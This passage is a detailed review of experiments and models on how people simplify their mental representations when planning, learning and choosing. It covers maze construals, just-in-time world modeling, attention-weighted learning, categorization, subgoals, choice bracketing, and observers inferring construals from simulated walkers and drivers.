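The third study used four new mazes with obstacles that mattered for the choice of route but lay far from the best path. Half the participants rated their awareness as before. The other half took the two-obstacle memory test, on an otherwise empty grid, and said how confident they were.

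The last two studies used the version with invisible obstacles, which participants could uncover with the mouse only before they began to move. The five studies had 825 participants in total, and the predictions of value-guided construal were related to every measure.

| Version of the task | People | Measure | Change when the predicted probability rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
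| Obstacles stay visible | 161 | awareness, from 0 to 1 | up by 0.13 |
| Obstacles disappear at the first step | 162 | awareness, from 0 to 1 | up by 0.12 |
| Important obstacles far from the path | 78 | recall | odds of a correct answer 1.9 times as high |
| Important obstacles far from the path | 78 | awareness, from 0 to 1 | up by 0.18 |
| Mouse uncovers obstacles, original mazes | 167 | whether the person uncovered it | odds 2.0 times as high |
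| Mouse uncovers obstacles, new mazes | 179 | whether the person uncovered it | odds 2.2 times as high |

Ho and colleagues used two control groups that did not plan, and matched each new participant to one of the original ones. One group saw the same mazes for as long as their counterparts had studied them, but their task was to press a key if a red dot appeared. The other group followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along their counterparts' exact paths. Both groups then answered the same questions about the obstacles.

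Value-guided construal still predicted the planners' answers after the analysis controlled for the answers from these two groups. Its effect on recall fell by only about a tenth, but its effect on confidence fell by more than 60%, from 0.104 to 0.039, and its effect on awareness in the same mazes fell by almost 70%, from 0.175 to 0.054. Recall is therefore better evidence for a representation that comes from planning, and much of what the awareness ratings measure would be there without planning.

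Ho and colleagues also compared their theory with ten other predictors. Two came from search algorithms, which simulate sequences of moves and encounter whatever lies along a promising route. Two more came from the *successor representation*, which describes each place by the places a person is likely to visit from it. The rest were simpler, such as an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal or the path taken. They put all of them into one statistical model, removed them one at a time, and recorded how much worse the model fitted.

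Removing value-guided construal always worsened the fit the most or second most. Removing distance from the path taken worsened it more in three analyses, one in the first study and two in the second, all of awareness ratings in the original twelve mazes. In the first study, removing distance raised the measure of misfit by 1,080 points, while removing value-guided construal raised it by 499. In the mazes with important obstacles far from the path, removing value-guided construal had the larger effect, raising misfit by 484 points for awareness and 112 for recall, compared with 72 and 6 for removing distance.

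These results make it hard to explain people's memory by nearness alone. They give weaker support to the claim that people "optimally balance" complexity and usefulness. That claim requires people's representations to match the optimal ones given by the formula, but a positive effect only shows that people represent more of the obstacles that score highly.

### Keeping a simplification too long

In value-guided construal, the best construal depends only on the current task. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* adds a penalty for switching from one way of simplifying to another. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths ran two preregistered online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, using mazes with notched blocks. The notches were little use in the early mazes but offered shortcuts in later ones, as Ho explains in his essay for SPSP.

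Participants ignored the notches while these were useless, which made planning easier, but many kept ignoring them when the notches would have provided helpful shortcuts. A computational model that penalized both representing detail and switching between construals accounted for participants' good and bad choices and their reaction times. Ho compares switching between construals to switching between languages, which also takes effort.

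Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a notch saves three steps, representing it takes effort equal to one step, and switching to that representation takes effort equal to four more. Someone new to the mazes gains the equivalent of two steps by taking the notch into account. Someone who has been treating the blocks as solid would lose the equivalent of two steps by starting to account for it, and therefore walks around. The two people have the same goal and see the same maze, so an observer who does not know their history has no reason to expect different paths.

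A false belief could again produce the same path, since a person who has passed twenty useless notches might reasonably expect the next to be useless too. Reaction times may help distinguish the two explanations, because working out a new way to see the maze should take time.

Under either explanation, someone who has just finished a long run of mazes without useful shortcuts is more likely to miss the next shortcut, so an observer should assign a lower prior probability to their noticing it.

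### Attention spills over to nearby obstacles

In value-guided construal, an obstacle's position matters only through its effect on the plan. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues) reports that position also matters more directly. The evidence comes from a reanalysis of Ho and colleagues' first two studies and a laboratory experiment that tested 35 people with new mazes.

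For each obstacle, the researchers ranked the others by distance and tested whether a person's awareness of those others predicted awareness of the obstacle itself. In the first dataset, awareness of the two nearest neighbours had positive effects of 0.26 and 0.29, while awareness of the two furthest obstacles had negative effects of −0.13 each. People who were aware of one obstacle also tended to be aware of its neighbours, whether or not those were useful. The pattern remained after the researchers removed the part of the awareness ratings that value-guided construal predicts, and it disappeared when they shuffled the obstacles' positions.

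People's ratings also depended on the layout of the maze. They came closer to the predictions of value-guided construal when the useful obstacles were mostly on the left or mostly on the right of the screen. This fits older vision research, which found that people can favour one half of the visual field fairly easily. In three of these one-sided mazes, though, participants on average attended to the wrong side.

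da Silva Castanheira and colleagues then added a "spotlight" to the theory. For each obstacle, the new model averages the original prediction with those for all obstacles within three squares. A useless obstacle beside an important one therefore becomes more likely to enter the construal, and an important one surrounded by useless ones becomes less likely to. The spotlight improved the fit in all three datasets. In the laboratory data, however, the improvement came entirely from mazes with useful obstacles on both sides, and in the one-sided mazes the original theory fitted better.

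Some people showed strong spillover and others almost none. Those with more spillover also distinguished more sharply between obstacles they were aware of and obstacles they were not. People's habit of favouring one side of the screen was very stable. How strongly a person did so in one-sided mazes correlated at 0.88 with how strongly they did so in balanced ones, where it served no purpose. Giving each person their own spotlight width improved the model's fit far more than using the same width for everyone. Seven of the 35 participants showed too little spillover for the researchers to estimate a width, and they urge caution because each person completed few trials.

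One result does not fit well with the idea that people choose efficient construals. Participants finished faster on trials where their ratings departed further from the predictions of value-guided construal. The mazes were easy, with 95% solved in under 20 seconds and close to the best path, so a poor construal may have done little harm to performance. The researchers suggest that other influences, such as the one-sided layouts, affected both speed and awareness.

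In the published peer review, one reviewer suggested that the spillover might instead occur because people trace the route through the maze with their attention, which would spread to whatever is near the route. The authors replied that people remember important obstacles far from the path better than unimportant ones close to it, which tracing alone cannot explain. They accept that participants may also trace the route.

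### Building the picture during planning

A more basic objection to value-guided construal is that simplifying in this way would save a person no work. Before choosing a construal, they would have to find out how good each one is by testing its plan against the full maze. Doing this for many construals takes more work than planning once with all the obstacles.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a way to avoid the problem. In their model, a person starts with a minimal mental picture, which in the maze task contains only the circle, the goal and the central cross. She imagines a path to the goal and follows it in her mind one step at a time, checking the real maze for anything in the way of the next step. If she finds an obstacle, she adds it to her picture and plans again from that point. Obstacles that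 she has not needed for a while gradually fade from memory. By the time she reaches the goal in her imagination, she has built a construal without comparing it with any others.

In 40 randomly generated mazes, the model represented very few objects, fewer on average than value-guided construal did. It also gave the best balance of path length, memory and computation under most assumptions about how heavily to weight each. Representing everything from the start was better when computation was weighted heavily and memory lightly.

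Chen and colleagues tested both models on Ho and colleagues' data and on a new task in which people predict where a ball will land after falling through a set of obstacles. For value-guided construal, they used the best-fitting version, in which people revise the construal as they plan. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average responses to each object.

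| Data | Just-in-time model | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of maze obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovering with the mouse, original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovering with the mouse, new mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Recall of objects around a falling ball | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Recall in ball scenes built to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The recall data from the mazes barely distinguish the two models, because their predictions correlate at 0.95. The gap in the mouse data is much larger, but the task favours the newer, just-in-time model. When every obstacle starts out invisible, people can't weigh up an obstacle before finding it, and a natural way to look for obstacles is to move the mouse along an intended path until one appears, which is nearly what the just-in-time model describes. The result therefore doesn't show that people plan in the same way when they can see the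 whole maze.

The last row is the strongest evidence. Chen and colleagues showed 50 new participants scenes for which the two models make opposite predictions. Some scenes contained an obstacle that the ball was certain to hit but that made no difference to where it landed. According to value-guided construal, people have no reason to represent this obstacle, but in the just-in-time model they encounter it every time they imagine the ball falling. Other scenes contained an obstacle that the ball would hit only about half the time, but that would change where it landed. Value-guided construal predicts that people are more likely to represent this second kind of obstacle, and the just-in-time model predicts the opposite. People remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicts. Chen and colleagues had fitted both models to the earlier ball experiment and used them here unchanged.

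Further experiments made it unlikely that people simply remember what they look at. In one, some obstacles were part of the background, so the ball passed through them, and people remembered these less well than solid obstacles in the same positions. Another used pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a teleporter's entrance and exit swapped places, so the ball hit different obstacles. People remembered obstacles in 69% of cases when the ball hit them, and did no better than chance when it didn't.

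But people predicting a ball's fall don't have to choose an action, so they lack the reason a route planner has to ask what would happen if an obstacle weren't there. Chen and colleagues did not run a matching experiment with mazes, so the clearest evidence against value-guided construal comes from a different task than the one Ho and colleagues proposed it for. Chen and colleagues also expect people in familiar places to combine the two approaches, for example by starting from landmarks they know are useful and adding others as they go.

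### Do memory and awareness show what people planned with?

All these comparisons depend on measurements taken after or around the planning itself. Somewhat reassuringly, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues report that awareness ratings for the maze obstacles correlated at 0.86 with recall and at 0.76 with how often people uncovered the same obstacles with the mouse. Since different people provided each measure, these correlations compare averages. They show that the same obstacles stand out whichever measure is used, but not that one person's rating is a good guide to what that person had in mind, which is what an observer watching a single person needs.

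Each measure also has its own possible source of error. For the awareness ratings, participants saw the finished maze again with an obstacle highlighted. Someone who didn't remember the obstacle could still rate it highly after seeing from the picture that it would have been in the way. The recall test makes this inference harder because it removes the other obstacles.

Recall can fail in the opposite direction, by suggesting that a person didn't plan with an obstacle when she did. In the just-in-time model, an obstacle may shape the first part of a plan and fade from memory before the end. The version of value-guided construal with revisions makes a similar prediction, since it gives less weight to obstacles that matter only for the first few moves.

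Mouse and gaze records include things that a person inspected but left out of the plan, and gaze records can also miss things the person considered. In da Silva Castanheira and colleagues' laboratory study, participants were told to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen and did so on most trials. They were still more aware of the useful obstacles than of the useless ones, so a record of where they looked would have shown almost nothing about their construals.

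Dai, Gopnik and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by having people choose a level of detail openly. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), 70 participants played alchemists who had to discover how the temperature, colour and weight of several flasks affect one another. Before each experiment, they chose whether to see the results at coarse, medium or fine resolution. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. At the end of each task, participants used what they had learned to reach targets, such as giving a flask a particular weight.

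People chose medium resolution 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%. Over the four tasks, medium rose from 35% to 46% and coarse fell from 25% to 17%. If people had wanted to keep things as simple as possible, they would have favoured coarse. Medium didn't seem easier to use either, since people took about seven and a half seconds per decision at every resolution. People who used medium more often also reached somewhat more of the targets (a correlation of 0.24), though their choice of resolution may not have been the cause.

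Dai and colleagues explain the choices by *representational empowerment*, which measures how far changes to a person's model of the world could expand the range of goals she can reach. It predicted the choice of resolution better than either a rule of minimising uncertainty or a rule of maximising control over the flasks. The control rule was the better predictor of which flask people chose to experiment on. A trade-off between usefulness and simplicity would also produce a preference for medium resolution, so the result is compatible with the general idea behind value-guided construal. The main difference is that Dai and colleagues' measure includes what a representation makes possible later, while Ho and colleagues' formula covers only the current maze.

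With this method, researchers don't have to infer the choice from memory or behaviour. However, it records only the resolution of the readings on the screen, and a person who asks for fine readings may still think of a flask as simply hot or cold. The study also examines how much detail people want about each thing, whereas the maze experiments examine which things they include.

### What an observer has to assume

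An observer who infers construals from actions has to assume one of these accounts or a mixture of them. Banerjee and colleagues, for instance, base their attention-aware inverse planning on value-guided construal. In many situations the choice would make little difference, since the two main models agree closely about most of the maze obstacles, but in others it determines what the observer infers.

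Suppose two routes to a goal look equally short, but an obstacle near the far end blocks the right-hand one. A woman goes left. According to value-guided construal, she almost certainly had the obstacle in mind, because a plan made without it would go right half the time and get stuck. The just-in-time model gives only about an even chance that she did, because she would have come across the obstacle in her imagination only if she tried the right-hand route first. If she started with the left-hand route, she would have reached the goal without considering the other side. Everyone goes left either way, so watching more people in this maze, or the same woman again, would not show whether they had the obstacle in mind.

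The difference would affect whether an assistant warns someone about the obstacle. If roadworks close the left-hand route the next day, a woman who never considered the obstacle may set off to the right and have to come back, while one who knows about it needs no warning. An assistant that relied on value-guided construal would say nothing, and one that relied on the just-in-time model would probably mention the obstacle.

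Given the other findings, her construal may also include a useless obstacle because it stands beside a useful one, or omit a useful notch because earlier notches led nowhere. An observer could give each account some probability and update those probabilities from the data, but each account adds construals that fit the same walk.

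## Experiments on the features, categories and subgoals people use

The maze experiments measured construals through memory, awareness ratings and mouse movements. Researchers who study how people learn, categorise things and divide tasks into subgoals more often infer people's representations from their choices. They use a model with a few unknown parameters, such as the weight a person gives to colour, and find the values that make the person's choices most probable. An observer outside the laboratory has to do the same, but researchers have an easier task because they set the rewards and can collect as many choices as participants are willing to make.

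### Which features people learn from

The neuroscientist Yael Niv and her group at Princeton study tasks in which most of what people see is irrelevant. In *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (Leong, Radulescu and colleagues, 2017), 25 people lay in a brain scanner and chose repeatedly among three pictures, each combining a face, a landmark and a tool. Only one of these dimensions mattered in each game of 25 trials. If it was tools, choosing the picture with one particular tool, such as the wrench, won points 75% of the time, and choosing a picture without it won 25% of the time. Participants knew that only one dimension mattered and had to find out which.

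In the model, a person learns a value v for each feature. The value V of a picture is a weighted sum:

V = φ(face) × v(face) + φ(landmark) × v(landmark) + φ(tool) × v(tool)

The attention weights φ add up to one. After seeing the reward r, the person updates each of the three features in the picture she chose:

new v = old v + η × φ × (r − V)

Here η is the learning rate. Attention therefore enters twice, when she compares the pictures and again when she learns from the result.

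Suppose all values start at zero, η is 0.3, and a woman gives tools a weight of 0.8 and the other two dimensions 0.1 each. She picks a picture with a wrench and wins a point. The value of the wrench rises by 0.24, and the values of the face and landmark in the same picture rise by 0.03 each. On the next trial, those three features appear in three different pictures. The picture with the wrench is now worth 0.19 to her and the others almost nothing, so with a little noise (β = 0.1) she picks it 77% of the time. Someone who weighted the dimensions equally would have no reason to prefer any of the three, so her second choice is evidence about what she attended to on the first trial.

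Leong and colleagues measured the weights instead of estimating them from choices. They used an eye tracker and a program that classified brain activity by what the person was attending to. In a separate task, where the researchers told participants what to attend to, the program was right 87% of the time. The researchers then compared four versions of the model, which used the measured weights in choice, in learning, in both or in neither. The version that used them in both predicted choices best for 21 of the 25 people.

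This is good evidence that attention shapes what people learn from, but weaker evidence that an observer could recover attention from choices, because the researchers inferred choices from attention. The two measures of attention correlated at only 0.34, and the researchers used each person's choices to decide how far to trust each measure, so the check is not fully independent of behaviour. The most attended dimension also changed on about a third of trials, so an observer would have roughly three choices to work from before the weights shifted.

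Earlier studies, including *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms* (Niv, Daniel and colleagues, 2015), had inferred attention from choices or self-reports. *Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task* also relies on choices alone. Its method can't estimate weights trial by trial, so it fits one set per animal per day. The patterns it found were quite different from those of Leong and colleagues, but the species and the task differed too, so it is hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from the method. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (2025) returns to measuring attention, applying the same four models to rats with head direction in place of gaze.

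Geana (2014) tested the inferred representation differently, by acting on it. While people played one of these games, a model estimated from their choices what value they put on each feature. The experiment then showed them information chosen to make it easier or harder to work out which dimension mattered. The manipulation worked when the estimates came from a gradual learning model like the one above, but not when they came from a Bayesian model, which tracks the probability of every possible answer. This test is more relevant to an assistant than a good fit to past choices, because the assistant would rely on the same kind of estimate to give someone useful information.

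A person could also make much the same choices without learning gradually. She might guess that the wrench matters, keep choosing it while it is rewarded, and try another guess when the rewards stop. Psychologists call this *serial hypothesis testing*. Fitting Leong and colleagues' model to her choices would suggest that nearly all her attention was on tools. But she has learned nothing about the faces she saw, so she has nothing to guide her next guess, while a gradual learner has some idea of which faces led to rewards.

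To separate the two, Song, Baah and colleagues (2022), in *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically*, had 102 people build their own pictures. On each trial, participants chose a colour, a shape and a texture, or let the computer pick any of these at random. People probably weren't testing the dimensions they left to the computer, and a choice among ready-made pictures wouldn't show this. Everyone played 18 games of 30 trials. One, two or all three dimensions mattered, and in half the games the participants knew how many.

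With 64 possible choices on each trial, random guessing would give a person's actual choice a probability of 1.6%. The Bayesian model gave it 4.5% on average, gradual learning 11.8% and serial hypothesis testing 16.0%. The best model combined the last two and gave it 20.2%. In this model, a person tests one rule at a time but uses gradually learned values to pick the next rule. People relied more on hypothesis testing when they knew that a single dimension mattered, and more on gradual learning when they knew that all three did.

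After each game, participants reported which features they thought had mattered. They more often included irrelevant features when only one dimension mattered and they didn't know this. These reports would be a good way to check what a model infers about a particular person, but Song and colleagues used them to compare types of game, and judged the models by how well they predicted choices.

In most experiments of this kind, participants know in advance how many dimensions matter, unlike people learning a real task. An (2025) had people without this information arrange options by estimated value, and found that their choices still became organised around the true dimensions.

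### How people sort things

People also rely on some features more than others when they sort things into categories. A standard way to estimate which ones is the *generalized context model*, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s. As the course notes *Introduction to Categorization Models* explain, the model assumes that people store the examples they have seen and judge a new item by its total similarity to the examples in each category. The similarity of two items x and y is

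s(x, y) = exp(−c × (w₁ × |x₁ − y₁| + w₂ × |x₂ − y₂| + …))

The difference between the items on each feature counts in proportion to that feature's attention weight w. The weights add up to one, and c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The probability that a person puts x in category A is x's total similarity to the examples in A, divided by x's total similarity to all the examples.

Suppose people learn from two cards. One shows a small light circle and belongs to category A, and the other shows a large dark circle and belongs to B. Size and shade predict the category equally well, so these cards don't reveal which feature a person is using. Cards that mix the features do. If small and light count as 0, large and dark count as 1, and c is 3, the model gives these probabilities of answering A:

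| The person | Small light | Large dark | Large light | Small dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorts only by size | 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| sorts only by shade | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| average of these two people | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| gives size and shade equal weight | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |

For example, for the person who sorts by size, the large light circle is at distance 1 from the A card and 0 from the B card, so the probability of A is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + 1), or 5%.

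To estimate someone's weights, researchers search for the values of w and c that make that person's answers most probable. Answers to one mixed card aren't enough to determine both values. Someone who answers A to the large light circle 5% of the time may sort only by size with c at 3, or may give size three quarters of the weight with c at 6. The original cards distinguish these cases, because the first person gets them wrong about one time in 20 and the second about one time in 400.

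The last two rows of the table are identical. An observer who pools the two people's answers will conclude that people give size and shade equal weight. This is wrong about both people, and seeing more pairs like them would only make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

Looking at each person separately solves the problem if each person gives enough answers. Suppose each of the two people judges the large light circle 20 times, and the one who sorts by size answers A once and the other answers A 19 times. Giving each person their own weights makes these 40 answers nearly 400 million times as probable as giving both people equal weights. But if 40 people judge the circle once each and 20 of them answer A, we can't tell whether the group is divided or everyone in it is undecided.

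When each person gives several answers, but too few to estimate that person's weights separately, researchers can use a mixture model. They assume that there are a few kinds of people, each kind with its own weights, and estimate which kind each person belongs to. The result depends on which kinds the researchers allowed for.

Gaze can also serve as a check here, since people look more at the relevant features as their sorting improves, and some researchers use gaze records in the model instead of estimated weights. The model also needs a measure of how different the items seem to people. This is simple to get for circles on cards, but for natural objects researchers usually have to estimate it from similarity judgements, which they also use to compare people with machines.

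### How people divide a task

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues propose that people choose subgoals that save planning. In their introductory example, someone walking from work to a post office she rarely visits might first head for a café she knows and work out the rest from there. If every junction offers three ways on, a six-step trip has 729 possible routes, but splitting it in the middle leaves two three-step problems with 27 routes each. According to the theory, the best subgoals minimise the steps walked plus the time spent planning, averaged over all the trips a person might have to make.

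In the experiment, 806 people each learned to find their way around one of 30 networks of eight places. The places were at random positions on a circle so that people couldn't navigate by direction, and during a trip they saw only the connections from their current place. After 30 longer trips, with short ones in between, they answered 21 questions. In ten, they planned a trip and chose a place they would visit along the way. In another ten, they said directly which place they would set as a subgoal, and in the last, they said which place they would pick for instant teleportation.

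The theory predicted the answers better than two earlier theories did, on the assumption that people search short routes before longer ones. A simple rule, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes, predicted the answers even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use this rule as a less demanding substitute for the full calculation.

Correa and colleagues asked people to report their subgoals and checked the reports against the paths those people had taken earlier. They looked at trips where the person had taken one of several equally short routes. When they had asked directly for a subgoal, the route passed through the place the person named in 75.4% of cases, compared with the 70.5% expected from choosing among the shortest routes at random. The difference is statistically reliable, but a path is clearly poor evidence of a subgoal when most of the shortest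 routes pass through that subgoal anyway. The questions came minutes after the trips, which may have weakened the link between reports and paths. But the instructions had suggested setting subgoals, so people may have used them more than they otherwise would.

Correa and colleagues also used people's routes to infer how they chose subgoals. They modelled a person as first picking a subgoal and then taking one of the shortest routes through it, and compared theories of subgoals by how probable each made the recorded routes. The routes were again most probable under the simple rule. There were too few trips per person to fit the model to individuals, so this result describes the group.

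In Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, the task is to rebuild the outline of a tower from virtual blocks, and a subgoal is a rectangular part of the tower. Nobody can move a block once it is in place, so a bad start can make the rest impossible. The value of a subgoal g is

U(g) = P(g) − λ × C(g)

where P is the share of the tower it completes, C is the effort of planning it, and λ sets how much a person minds that effort.

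Binder and colleagues first checked their measure of effort, which was the number of arrangements a search program evaluates before it finds a solution. People could plan for as long as they liked but then had only four seconds to place each block, so they had to do their thinking beforehand. Across subgoals, the program's count correlated at 0.56 with the time people spent planning.

In a second experiment, people picked the easier of two equally large subgoals 73% of the time, and took less time than other participants had needed to plan even one. This shows that people can judge difficulty without working out a full plan. It does not show whether they prefer easy subgoals, because the instructions asked them to pick the one that seemed easier to complete quickly.

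The third experiment tested whether people think beyond the next subgoal. Two samples of 100 people each made 12 choices between subgoals that were about equally large and equally hard to plan but differed in how hard they made the rest of the tower to finish. This time they had to build the whole tower. Models that included later subgoals explained the choices better than a model that included only the next one, and the result held in the second sample, which used new towers. The experiment could not establish how far ahead people looked.

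The evidence about any one person was weak. In the first sample, the average participant's 12 choices were only about 1.4 times as probable if the person looked ahead as if the person didn't, and in the second sample only about 1.3 times. An observer who began undecided would end up less than 60% sure that such a person looked ahead. As a rough check on individual differences, Binder and colleagues asked people afterwards how often they had considered later subgoals. The models that looked ahead fit the choices reliably better for those who answered "usually" or "always", and no better for those who answered "rarely" or "never".

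### Whether people treat two decisions as one

People can also fail to put together things that belong together. Economists say that a person *brackets narrowly* if she makes each of several related choices as if it were the only one, and *brackets broadly* if she considers them jointly. In a well-known problem from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices at once:

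- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of winning $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

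These people cannot have been bracketing broadly. But Ellis and Freeman (2020) point out in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* that the problem can't show that they bracketed narrowly, because no pair of answers would count against narrow bracketing. Ellis and Freeman therefore designed choices that could count against either kind. Each person made five decisions, some of which had two parts, and the payoff depended only on the total across the parts. Someone who brackets narrowly should choose the same thing whenever the same part comes up, whatever accompanies it. Someone who brackets broadly should never choose a total when another available total has more of everything. Neither test requires the researcher to know what the person likes.

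In one experiment, people divided money between two strangers. In one part of a two-part decision, they had $16 to divide, and on average they gave one stranger $6.80 and the other $9.20, as if they didn't much mind inequality. But the three quarters who bracketed narrowly, treating each part separately, gave $7.75 and $8.25. The tenth who bracketed broadly, considering both parts together, gave $2 and $14, then $12 and nothing in the other part, so each stranger got $14 in total. Both groups wanted equality and differed only in what they were trying to make equal. An observer who saw only the first part might well think that the broad bracketers favoured one stranger.

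The same confusion affects estimates of how cautious people are. Someone who turns down a small bet with good odds seems slightly cautious if she considers the bet by itself. If she considers it together with everything she owns, she would have to be extremely cautious to turn it down, because the bet hardly changes her wealth.

*Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) reports that, across three experiments, 40–43% of people made choices consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing. The rest fitted neither exactly. When the analysis allowed for mistakes and for how much each model rules out, narrow bracketing best described 74% of people. Ellis and Freeman could classify each person from only five decisions because they chose decisions for which the two ways of bracketing predict different answers.

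Such decisions do not always exist. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* proves that choices cannot reveal how a person brackets if, and only if, her preferences are additive, meaning that the value of two things together is always the sum of their separate values:

U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y)

For instance, someone who only wants as much money as possible takes the most profitable option in each part, which also gives her the highest total. She therefore makes the same choices however she brackets them.

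In a shopping experiment, Ellis and Freeman set the payoff of every combination of goods themselves, so differences in taste could not explain the choices. Narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less than broad bracketers on the two-part decisions. In online follow-ups, the researchers also recorded what people looked at. In one version of the investment task, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen enough to combine the two parts but did not do so. In the online shopping task, a similar share used a calculator to work out the payoff of a combination that required both parts, so they had considered the parts together at some point, even though their choices fitted narrow bracketing.

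## Tests with simulated people whose representation is known

When the demonstrator is a program, researchers know what it represents and can check an observer's answer directly. The simplest tests use only two construals.

### Walkers who miss the notches

Rane and colleagues used three of their mazes with walk-through notches, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. The yellow goal is always reachable. The path to the pink goal is also open in one maze, but it goes through a notch in the other two.

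They then programmed four walkers. Two know that they can walk through notches, and two treat every block as solid. In each pair, one prefers pink and the other yellow. Two observers received each walker's paths through the three mazes. The reward-only observer assumed that every walker knows about notches, while the joint observer estimated the walker's preference and construal together.

Three of the walkers go to their preferred goal every time, so their preferences are easy to infer. The fourth prefers pink but treats blocks as solid, so it goes to pink once and to yellow twice. The joint observer correctly inferred that this walker prefers pink, while the reward-only observer inferred with great confidence that it prefers yellow.

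Rane and colleagues assigned each walker one of two construals and gave the joint observer the same two to choose from. The walkers therefore didn't choose a construal by weighing usefulness against simplicity, although the researchers present the joint observer as a way of inverting value-guided construal. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a hard-coded list like theirs would not be enough.

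### How people judged the same walkers

Rane and colleagues also showed replays of the walks to 100 people. For each walker, participants answered true-or-false questions about whether it realised that it could walk through notches and whether it preferred pink to yellow. Since the walkers were programs, the researchers could mark the answers right or wrong.

| Walker | People who inferred the preference correctly |
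|---|---|
| knows about notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| knows about notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| treats blocks as solid, prefers yellow | 98% |
| treats blocks as solid, prefers pink | 70% |

Someone who ignored the notches and named the goal each walker visited most often would get the first three right and the last one wrong. So only the last walker tests whether people take construals into account. Most did, since 70 of the 100 said this walker preferred pink. Only two said the same of the other walker that treats blocks as solid, and Rane and colleagues confirm in the 2024 version that the difference is far larger than chance would produce.

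However, the instructions gave participants nearly the whole solution to the hard case. Participants read that notches can be hard to see and that a walker might not be paying attention to them. They also read that each walker always picks its preferred colour if that goal seems accessible, and that pink may seem inaccessible to someone who overlooks the notches. The experiment shows that most people can apply such an explanation once they have it, but not that they would think of it themselves. Even with the explanation, 30% gave the same wrong answer as the reward-only observer.

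Rane and colleagues report that people's answers about preferences correlate at 0.970 with the joint observer's and at 0.757 with the reward-only observer's. Each correlation is computed from only four points, one per walker. On a scale from −1 (certain of yellow) to 1 (certain of pink), an observer that is certain and right about all four walkers would correlate with people's average answers at 0.970, and one that is equally certain but wrong about the fourth walker would correlate at 0.757. The correlations therefore add no information beyond the number of walkers each observer got right, which was four for the joint observer and three for the reward-only observer. They also do not reflect that people were divided about the hard walker while the joint observer was almost certain.

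### Drivers who overlook ice

Banerjee and colleagues allow many more construals and let the simulated person choose among them. In their first test, a car drives up a grid towards a goal worth 100 points. It loses 100 points for hitting a parked car or a wall, which also ends the trip, 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and one or two for each move. Ice carries no penalty itself, but a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4 and may hit something.

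A construal here is a set of objects and, as in value-guided construal, one with a higher value of representation (VOR) is more probable. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias H, which makes some kinds of object more or less likely to enter the construal whether or not they are useful:

P(C | s, λ) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + H(s, C))

H(s, C) = λ_ice × (ice patches in C) + λ_cone × (cones in C) + λ_parked × (parked cars in C)

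A driver from North Dakota might have a positive λ_ice from years of winter driving, while a driver from southern California might have a negative one. In one scene, a driver with a λ_ice of −10 crosses the first of two ice patches but avoids the second. A driver with a λ_ice of −100 crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

The observer knows the rewards and wants to estimate the three weights. It can't see the construal, so it adds up the probability of the trip over all the construals the driver might have had:

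P(ζ | λ) = Σ_C P(C | s₁, λ) × π_C(a₁ | s₁) × π_C(a₂ | s₂) × …

Here s₁ is the starting state, where the driver picks a construal for the whole trip, and π_C is the policy of someone who plans with construal C. The observer multiplies these sums across trips and searches for the weights that maximize the product.

Suppose there is one ice patch, and noticing it raises the driver's expected score by eight points, minus one point for representing it. Drivers who notice the patch cross it on 10% of trips, and drivers who don't notice it cross it on 90%.

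| λ_ice | Probability of noticing the ice | Probability of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 10% |
| −7 | 50% | 50% |
| −10 | 5% | 86% |
| −50 | almost 0% | 90% |

One crossing is more than eight times as probable with a weight of −10 as with a weight of 0, so the observer quickly learns that the driver has a bias. The observer would need several hundred trips like this one to tell −10 from −50, because drivers with either weight nearly always overlook the ice. It would take far fewer trips in a scene where ice mattered more. If noticing the ice were worth 30 points, a driver with a weight of −10 would almost always notice it, and a driver with −50 almost never would.

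The weights describe a driver's habit, but the same calculation can also give the probability of a construal on a particular trip. In the example, an observer who knows that the weight is −7 and sees the driver cross the ice can be 90% sure that the driver overlooked it this time. If the weight is 0, that probability is below 1%. Banerjee and colleagues tested how well the observer recovers the weights, but not how well it recovers the construals on individual trips.

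### Why the dangerous biases are hard to find

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, drawing each weight at random between −50 and 50. Every driver made five trips in each of 25 scenes. The observer accurately recovered the weights for ice and cones over much of the range, but was less accurate for parked cars.

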